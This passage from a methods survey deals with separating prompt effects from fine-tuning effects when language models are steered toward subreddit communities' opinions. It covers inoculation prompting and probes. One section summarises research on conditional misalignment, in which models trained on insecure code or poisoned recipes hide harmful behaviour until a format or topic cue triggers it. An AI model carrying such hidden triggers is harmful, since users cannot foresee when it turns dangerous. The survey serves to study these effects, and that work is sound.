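Scott and Roberts conclude that metadata improves the reward model but reduces the benefit to the tuned model. They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue, such as a busy forum or a popular hour, instead of learning what makes a reply suit its conversation. The Falcon results fit this explanation on all four measures. Pythia, however, became less toxic and slightly less sycophantic with the metadata than without it, so the evidence for a general rule comes from only one small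 model, Falcon.

None of these tests measures a match with a community's views. A reward model that is given the subreddit might be what a researcher needs to imitate that subreddit, even if it makes a general assistant worse. The experiment added the subreddit and the posting time together, so either could have caused the change.

The toy model suggests that the failure could also have come from removing a label the reward model had learned to depend on. The tuning run without metadata used ordinary chatbot conversations, which have no subreddit or posting time. If the other run used them too, its reward model had to score replies without this metadata or with invented metadata.

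### Training a model to work with and without its label

Experiments on pretraining show how large that dependence can be and how to reduce it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to eight billion weights, putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They computed the loss only on the document's text, so the models learned to use the domain without learning to predict it.

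Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on documents that were each labelled with their domain. Without a domain in the prompt, it averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally. Dropping the labels for the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7, which a normally trained model reached only with 50% more text. Mixing 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave 56.4. The researchers ran each version once, but the fall to 50.3 is large compared with the other differences.

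A researcher could apply the same remedy to subreddits by leaving the subreddit's name out of a tenth of the training examples. This would train the model on some unlabelled prompts, though its answers to such prompts would lean towards the average of all the communities.

Labels improved training even when they were meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was again 56.7. The labels apparently helped by marking which documents belong together. This suggests that, in label-conditioned training, an arbitrary code might work for a community without a recognisable name, such as the retweet networks that Chu and colleagues studied. A meaningful name remains useful after training, because users can draw on its associations. Accuracy on common-sense questions was 60.9% when the questions followed www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when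 they followed boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts.

Context distillation goes further and removes the need for a label altogether. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it previously behaved with one. The researcher has the original model, with weights θ₀, answer many questions with the label in the prompt, deletes the label, and fine-tunes a copy on the answers. The aim is to minimise

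$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the questions. In the earlier marijuana example, the model answered yes with a probability of 0.27 when the prompt named r/Conservative and 0.55 when it had no label. After successful distillation, the copy answers 0.27 with no label.

This method moves the effect of a prompt into the model's weights, which saves money if the prompt was a long description or a set of demonstrations. It adds no information about the community, so the copy inherits any outdated view of the community that the original model had. He et al. used a closely related method when they trained models on answers that GPT-4o had written from a subreddit's comments. Those models could learn something new about the community because the answers drew on its comments.

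### When a training prompt suppresses what it asks for

Inoculation prompting reverses the procedure. The researcher trains the model on examples that show an unwanted trait, with a prompt that asks for the trait, then removes the prompt when the model is in use. The model then shows the trait much less often than if it had been trained on the same examples without the prompt.

Two teams developed inoculation prompting at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model to use both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English if later prompts left that sentence out, but it still often used capitals.

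The toy model shows why this could happen. Suppose the label "r/Conservative" already gives the right answer before training, so p is 0.30 with the label and 0.50 without it. The answer is yes in 30% of the training examples, so the average push is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Training changes nothing, and p without the label stays at 0.50. Tan and colleagues propose essentially this mechanism, in which a prompt that makes the trait less surprising leaves less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

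In an experiment with insecure computer code, training prompts that described the unwanted behaviour suppressed it, while similarly worded prompts that didn't describe it had no such effect. A name can have the same effect once the model has learned what it stands for. The same researchers first taught a small Qwen model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish and "You are Alice" with capitals. When they then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with "You are Bob" in the prompt, the name suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Of these prompts, "You are Bob" is the closest to a community label, because it doesn't describe the behaviour and works only through learned associations.

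Another of their tests resembles a dataset in which only some comments carry a label. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them without extra prompts answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half carried the Spanish instruction, the trained model reliably answered in French. By analogy, if r/Conservative comments carried a label and r/Liberal comments did not, the model's unlabelled answers might move towards r/Liberal instead of the average of the two.

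In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on 24,000 replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. They tested five training prompts that asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of these made the model less toxic than training without them and adding a safety instruction afterwards. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive, so it had still learned the useful part of the data.

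Across four experiments, prompts that drew out the unwanted trait more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, one training prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Changing only the prompt's first word, from "Behave" to "Respond", made it much less effective.

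If the same holds for communities, fine-tuning with a familiar name in the prompt might change the model's unlabelled answers less than fine-tuning with an unfamiliar one. The name "r/Conservative" already brings out many of the forum's views, so training would have less to change. A small forum's name brings out almost nothing at first, so training would have to change the model more, and more of that change could spread to prompts without the name. Neither team tested a subreddit's name, so this remains a prediction.

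The suppressed behaviour can still appear after the label is removed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that give harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On general questions, it gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they used a system prompt to request answers to the same questions as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%.

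The trigger can be a prompt's subject rather than its format. The team also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a harmful answer to "I feel bored on a road trip", but it did so 8.7% of the time when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. After inoculation prompting, system prompts that resembled the training prompt could bring the behaviour back, even when their meaning was the opposite.

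A subreddit's posts contain many such cues, including its slang, usual subjects and thread layout. A model trained with the label "r/Conservative" might therefore give that forum's answers to an unlabelled post that resembles the forum's posts, but give neutral answers to a plain survey question on the same issue.

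## Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of training

When a fine-tuned model is tested with a community label in its prompt, its score combines the effects of the training and the label. Separating them requires four scores, from testing the original model and the fine-tuned model each with and without the label.

| | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A00 | A01 |
| Tuned model | A10 | A11 |

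The prompt effect is what the label adds while the weights stay fixed. It equals A01 − A00 for the original model and A11 − A10 for the tuned one. The learned effect is what training adds while the prompt stays fixed, which is A10 − A00 without the label and A11 − A01 with it. The interaction is the difference between the two prompt effects:

$$I = (A_{11} - A_{10}) - (A_{01} - A_{00}) = A_{11} - A_{10} - A_{01} + A_{00}.$$

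If the interaction is zero, the label adds as much after training as before. A positive value means that training made the label more useful. In the earlier toy model of label-conditioned training, naming r/Liberal has no effect before training but raises the probability of yes from 0.54 to 0.80 afterwards, so the interaction measured on that probability is 0.26. A negative value usually means that the label and the training overlap, so each adds less when the other is present.

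### The arithmetic on five political subreddits

The tests by He and colleagues fill three of the four cells. The table shows what their average scores on politics imply, in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Training adds, with label | Label adds, after training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 2.8 | A00 − 58.8 |
| Shared topics | GPT-3.5 | 9.3 | 1.7 | A00 − 49.5 |
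| New topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 5.4 | A00 − 49.5 |
| New topics | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | A00 − 60.3 |

GPT-3.5 gained more from training than Llama did on shared topics but less on new ones, so the 9.3 figure is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 learns more from such data. The community label's effect after training also depended on the domain. In the diet forums, the label lowered all four averages by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

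The missing cell is A00, the original model without a label. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that a model without steering returns the same distribution of answers for every group. This limits its score. One test question asks for the main concern about young people using marijuana. GPT-4o attributed "mental health deterioration" to three of the five subreddits, "gateway to harder drugs" to r/Conservative and "increased addiction rates" to r/AskThe_Donald. Without a label, a model gives the same answer for all five, so it can match at most three of them.

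The limit is similar across the whole test. GPT-4o's answers for r/Liberal and r/Conservative had a kappa of 0.01, or about 26% raw agreement if each forum used the four letters equally often. On the other 74% of questions, a single answer can match only one of the two forums. The best possible set of single answers would therefore match the two forums at most about 63% of the time on average (26 + 74/2).

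If A00 is 40 on shared topics, the interaction is −18.8 for Llama and −9.5 for GPT-3.5. Each average comes from about 140 answers and has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors in the four cells were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of about 8 points, and only Llama's value would clearly exceed the noise.

A large interaction also means that the label's contribution has no single value, because it depends on whether the label or the training is added first. With A00 at 40, Llama gains 23.0 points in total. If the label is added first, it contributes 21.6 points and training contributes 1.4. If training is added first, it contributes 20.2 points and the label contributes 2.8. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher should report all four cells instead of dividing the gain into shares.

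### Overlap, ceilings and overshoot

A score ceiling can produce a negative interaction even when the effects of the label and the training don't overlap. Suppose the original model answers 50% of the questions correctly, and the label alone or the training alone raises this to 80%. Each change multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. If the two work independently, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives 94%. The interaction is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16 points, although neither change reduced the other's effect on the odds.

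The apparent interaction in this example falls to zero when it is calculated in log-odds. But log-odds don't help if errors in the reference answers keep every score below, say, 65%. Combining two methods that each reach 60% can then raise the score by less than five percentage points.

Overshoot is another possible cause. In the earlier marijuana example, the original model answered yes with a probability of 0.55, and the label "r/Conservative" lowered this to 0.27. Suppose 0.27 is also the true share of members who would answer yes, and that fine-tuning without labels produces the same shift. Adding the label to the tuned model then applies the same log-odds shift a second time and lowers the probability to 0.10, so the match gets worse because the model exaggerates the community's view.

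*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that LoRA training can act like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity. If a community label shifts that activity in a similar direction, the effects of the label and the training could add up. The paper studied other tasks, though, so this is only a possible explanation for what happens with communities.

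Researchers can tell overlap from overshoot by looking at the answers as well as the scores. When the effects overlap, the tuned model's answers to prompts with the label stay close to those that the label or the training produces alone, whereas overshoot moves them beyond both.

### Controls on the prompt

A positive prompt effect doesn't prove that the model used information it had learned about the community. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) raises the same doubt about persona prompts, which may only activate surface features of language. The label prompt used by He and colleagues named a subreddit and told the model to choose the answer that best fits its members' opinions. That instruction might have an effect whichever subreddit the prompt names.

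Changing the community's name in the prompt while keeping the instruction the same helps separate the effect of the name from that of the instruction. An invented name, such as r/Velmontry, looks like a subreddit but has no associations from pretraining, while the name of another real community has associations that don't fit the target. Suppose a model's match with the target community's views scores 40 without a label, 45 with an invented name, 60 with the true name and 35 with the wrong real name. The instruction and format account for 5 points of the 20-point gain, and the true name accounts for the other 15. The fall from 45 to 35 shows that the wrong name pulls the answers away from the target community's views.

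The wrong label should belong to a community with different views. GPT-4o's answers for r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald agreed with a kappa of 0.59, so swapping those names might barely change a score. Swapping r/Conservative and r/Liberal would be a much stronger test. Kumar and colleagues chose replacements at random within a domain, so some of their swaps probably involved similar forums. The wrong name still made replies worse on average.

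A community description or thread also makes the prompt longer, which can affect the answer by changing where the question appears. To check for this, the researcher can replace the description or thread with neutral text of the same length, such as a passage about baking bread.

If the prompt has several parts, testing every combination shows whether they strengthen or weaken each other's effects. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) did this for demographic attributes with five models and five tasks, and found that adding attributes could reduce agreement with people. A prompt that can include or omit a label, a description and a thread has 2³ = 8 versions, which gives 16 conditions when a researcher tests both the original and the tuned model.

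A prompt without a label may still contain clues to the community. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that writing the prompt in the language of a country's questionnaire moved models towards that country's opinions more effectively than existing steering methods. A Reddit post could have a similar effect through its slang or subject. In that case, the prompt effect measures only what the label adds to those clues.

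### Controls on training and scoring

A tuned model may score higher because it has learned how people write on Reddit, or how GPT-4o phrases an answer, without learning anything specific to the community. Training a model on another community's text tests for this. If tuning a model on r/Liberal also improves its match with r/Conservative's answers, it has learned something that both sets of answers share. He and colleagues tuned a copy of the model for every subreddit but report each copy's score only on its own subreddit.

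Ghaffari and colleagues partly provide this control with an adapter trained on pooled data from all their communities. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text. Perplexity was 58.0 for the untuned model, 45.1 for the pooled adapter and 38.3 for the adapter trained with subreddit names. The pooled adapter therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without dividing the data by community. This estimate is rough because the adapters' test sets differed.

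The equivalent control for label-conditioned training is to shuffle the labels, keeping every example but giving it a label drawn at random from the same set. This breaks the link between names and communities. If a model trained on the shuffled labels does as well as one trained on the real labels, that link did not produce the gain. Gao and colleagues tested random strings but gave every document from one site the same string, so the model could still learn which documents belonged together.

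The results of fine-tuning also depend partly on chance, for example on the order of the training examples. Repeating the training with several random seeds measures this variation, but sampling several replies from one tuned model doesn't. Schwager and colleagues averaged five sets of replies per model, so their margins of error don't include differences between training runs.

Memorisation could also explain a model's match with a community's views. Testing on unseen topics prevents a model from reusing answers to similar training questions, and testing on posts written after both the pretraining and fine-tuning data prevents it from recalling the threads themselves. Goyal and colleagues did not split their nine months of comments by date, so their adapters could have been trained and tested on the same month's running jokes.

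An effect should also be larger than the paraphrase noise floor described earlier. The question, biography and instruction forms from Santurkar and colleagues could serve as paraphrases if the researcher averages over them instead of picking the best.

The final control is a judge that isn't told the community's label, so it can't simply favor replies that match its stereotype of that community. It would see real replies from members, under a code such as "community 3", and choose the generated reply that fits them better. The researcher would also have to remove phrases that reveal the prompt, such as "as a conservative". Using human judges doesn't solve the problem if they know the label. In the evaluation by Kumar and colleagues, the annotators' majority choice agreed with GPT-4's 69.8% of the time, but the annotators and GPT-4 were both told which subreddit the replies were for.

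### Testing a tuned model with the wrong template

A tuned model can appear to have learned nothing if the test prompt is unlike its training prompts. Ghaffari and colleagues avoided this by testing their adapters with the training template, which put the community's name in the system prompt and the post and earlier comments in the user's message. A survey question on its own would have lacked all of these cues.

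The invented scores below show how misleading such a test can be.

| Test prompt | Original model | Model tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40 | 41 |
| Training template, label left blank | 42 | 50 |
| Training template, true label | 55 | 66 |

With the plain question, training seems to add 1 point. In the training template, it adds 8 points without the label and 11 with it. What the model learned shows up mainly in prompts that resemble its training data.

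The same problem arises when a model trained without labels is given one, as in early trials by Kumar and colleagues that produced some disfluent text. Their main comparison avoided this mismatch but changed both the weights and the prompt, so its result does not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

Six tests would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. The original model, a model trained without community labels and a model trained with them would each be tested with the prompt's label filled in and with it left blank. Leaving some of the training labels blank, as described earlier, would mean that the model trained with labels had also seen blank ones during training.

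He and colleagues used the same weights for A10 and A11, but they introduced a different mismatch by training on open questions and testing on multiple-choice ones. This may have lowered both tuned scores, which would make the learned effect look smaller than it was.

### Comparing the same items

Every cell should use the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. For question i and community c, let a be 1 if the model gives the reference answer and 0 if not. The interaction for that question is

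$$d_{ic} = a^{11}_{ic} - a^{10}_{ic} - a^{01}_{ic} + a^{00}_{ic}.$$

Suppose a model gets a question wrong with neither the label nor the training, but gets it right with either one or both. The value is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means the effects of the label and the training overlap on that question. A question that the model answers correctly only with both has a value of +1. The researcher averages these values within each community and then across communities, so that a large forum doesn't dominate the result.

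Pairing the results by question makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose two cells score 60% and 63% on the same 100 questions. If the researcher treats them as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. If the cells differ on only nine questions, with the higher-scoring cell doing better on six and worse on three, the paired standard error is 3 points.

The scores He and colleagues published can be paired by community but not by question. With the community label present, training changed GPT-3.5's scores on shared political topics by 16.7, 10.0, 6.6, 0 and 13.3 points in the five subreddits, an average of 9.3 (standard error 2.9). Llama's scores changed by 2.5, 8.3, −3.3, −3.8 and 3.3 points, an average of 1.4 (standard error 2.3). GPT-3.5's gain on this test is therefore probably real, but Llama's could easily be zero.

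These standard errors are probably too small, because the subreddits share questions and some subreddits often have the same answer. A safer method is to resample whole questions many times, keeping all the communities' answers to each question together, and recalculate the average each time.

### Do biographies become redundant after fine-tuning?

Schwager and colleagues come closest to testing every combination of prompt content and training, although they simulated individual users of X instead of communities. They report in their abstract that biographies become redundant once the model is fine-tuned. The table shows how much adding a biography reduced the embedding distance between predicted and real replies in English.

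| Rest of the prompt | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No past replies | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Past replies included | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Even before any fine-tuning, the biography added almost nothing when the prompt already included the user's past replies. This is unsurprising, since another model had written the biography from those same replies, so it contained no independent facts about the user. A biography based on a separate interview might still have helped.

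Without past replies in the prompt, the biography's benefit fell from 0.102 before tuning to 0.011 after, an interaction of −0.091. The original model's replies were more than four times too long with or without a biography, so length can't explain the benefit before tuning. The biography may have supplied traits that most of these users shared, such as an informal style and an interest in politics. Training on 3,800 other users would have taught the model the same traits.

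Only the system prompt without a biography told the model to stay consistent with its earlier comments, and it did so even when the prompt contained none. Some of the biography's apparent benefit could have come from removing that confusing instruction. The paper also seems to describe a separately tuned model for each kind of prompt. If so, the two scores for "the tuned model" come from different weights.

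Whether the biography became redundant after tuning depends on the measure, and the differences in BLEU and ROUGE-1 are small. Adding a biography to past replies hardly changed BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, in the original model (0.054 to 0.053), but raised it from 0.077 to 0.083 in the tuned model. ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, rose from 0.182 to 0.190 in the original model and stayed at 0.229 in the tuned one.

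Training can also improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. In Luxembourgish, tuning Llama made its replies closer to the comments in wording (BLEU rose from 0.007 to 0.009) but further from them in meaning (embedding distance rose from 0.579 to 0.605). In German, BLEU rose from 0.065 to 0.095 and the distance hardly changed. An experimenter who measured only word overlap would have concluded that training worked in both languages.

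### What internal probes add

The four cells measure what a model writes, which may differ from what its internal activity contains. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from this activity, such as how a group divides on a survey question. The language model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang probed models' internal activity for knowledge of the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The probes matched the human answer distributions 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. They were competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation. The knowledge appeared rapidly in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the gap between knowledge and output to the final step, which converts internal activity into word probabilities.

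If a labelled prompt already brings a group's views into the model's internal activity, fine-tuning may improve the score mainly by helping the model express them. Probing the model's internal activity in all four cells could test this. If a probe predicts the community's answers equally well before and after training while the outputs improve, training probably changed how the model expresses the community's views more than what it knows about them.

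A probe also learns from the real answers used to train it, so its success doesn't come only from the language model. Some of the gain could come from correcting overconfident outputs. It would be useful to compare the probe with a simple correction of the model's output probabilities, fitted to the same survey data.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a probe could identify a demographic group from a model's internal representations even where those representations did not reflect real differences in opinion between groups. The paper examined 1,089 locations inside a model, using four forms of prompt. At each location, it compared the distances between the model's representations of the groups with the distances between the groups' survey answers. The two sets of distances matched at some locations, with a correlation of up to 0.63 after correcting for the number of locations searched.

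Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Jahanparast and colleagues identified features that respond to particular groups, and manipulating those features moved the model's outputs closer to or further from the groups' answers. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes only on the ideology of American lawmakers. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets when models wrote as those outlets, and adjusting the relevant parts of the models made their text more liberal or conservative.

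A subreddit's name might affect the model through the same left–right direction. If so, it would separate r/Liberal from r/Conservative well, but it would do less to separate r/Conservative from r/Anarcho_Capitalism, because some of their disagreements aren't between left and right.

*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with model outputs as predictors in more than 24 million configurations, covering seven models and six national elections. It describes probing as only sometimes more effective.

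### Isn't the label's effect learned too?

A label such as "r/Conservative" works only because the model learned something about the name in pretraining. One could therefore object that the four cells only compare earlier learning with later learning and don't separate prompting from learning.

A prompt effect is the result of changing the prompt while the weights stay fixed, and a learned effect is the result of one particular round of training. These terms describe what the experimenter changes, not where the model's knowledge comes from. Both effects depend on the starting model, which may be a base model or one that has already had instruction tuning, so researchers need to state exactly which version they started with.

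Deleting a community label from the prompt restores the original model's behaviour at once, while undoing fine-tuning means going back to the old weights. Researchers can inspect, date and alter the fine-tuning data, but they usually can't do this for the pretraining data that shaped the model's response to a label. They can therefore look for the cause in the training examples when a tuned model exaggerates a forum's views, but there may be no way to find the text responsible when a label produces the exaggeration.

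The effects of the prompt and of training would be easiest to separate for a community founded after the model's pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the community's name in the prompt should have little effect beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. Any further effect after label-conditioned training must come from the fine-tuning data.

### A minimal protocol

An experiment that follows from these points could be fairly small.

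1. Collect members' own answers or votes for the test, on topics absent from the training data and from dates after both rounds of training.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model per community without labels, and one model on all the communities with labels, leaving a tenth of the labels blank. Train a third version with shuffled labels. Repeat each with three seeds.
3. Test the original and tuned models on the same items with no label, the true label, a wrong label and an invented name, using five wordings of each prompt. Also test each community's copy on the other communities.
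4. Record a probability for each answer where possible. For written replies, use a judge that doesn't see the label.
5. Calculate the effects for each item, in both percentage points and log-odds, then average by community and resample whole questions to get a margin of error.

Each community needs ten sets of weights: the original and three versions with three seeds each. With four prompts and five wordings, the main comparison takes 200 answers per question. Testing 100 questions in each of five communities would take 100,000 short answers, which is manageable with a small open-weight model. Descriptions and threads would also need the neutral-text control.

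The main studies cover only parts of this design. He and colleagues did not test the original model without a label, and *STEER-BENCH* did not test the tuned model with one. The studies use different questions and training data, so results from one cannot fill the gap in the other.

| Study | Original, no label | Original, label | Tuned, no label | Tuned, label | Relevant controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
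| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unseen topics |
| *STEER-BENCH* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Off-topic demonstrations |
| Kumar and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, different weights | Wrong label, human judges |
| Suh and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | New questions, groups and surveys |
| Goyal and colleagues | GPT models only | GPT models only | Gemma and Qwen only | Gemma and Qwen only | Different vote cut-offs |
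| Ghaffari and colleagues | Untuned run, label not specified | Untuned run, label not specified | Pooled adapter | Yes, different weights | Pooled training data |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Randomly chosen tone |
| Schwager and colleagues | Yes | Biography or past replies instead | Yes | Biography or past replies instead | Unseen users, repeated sampling |
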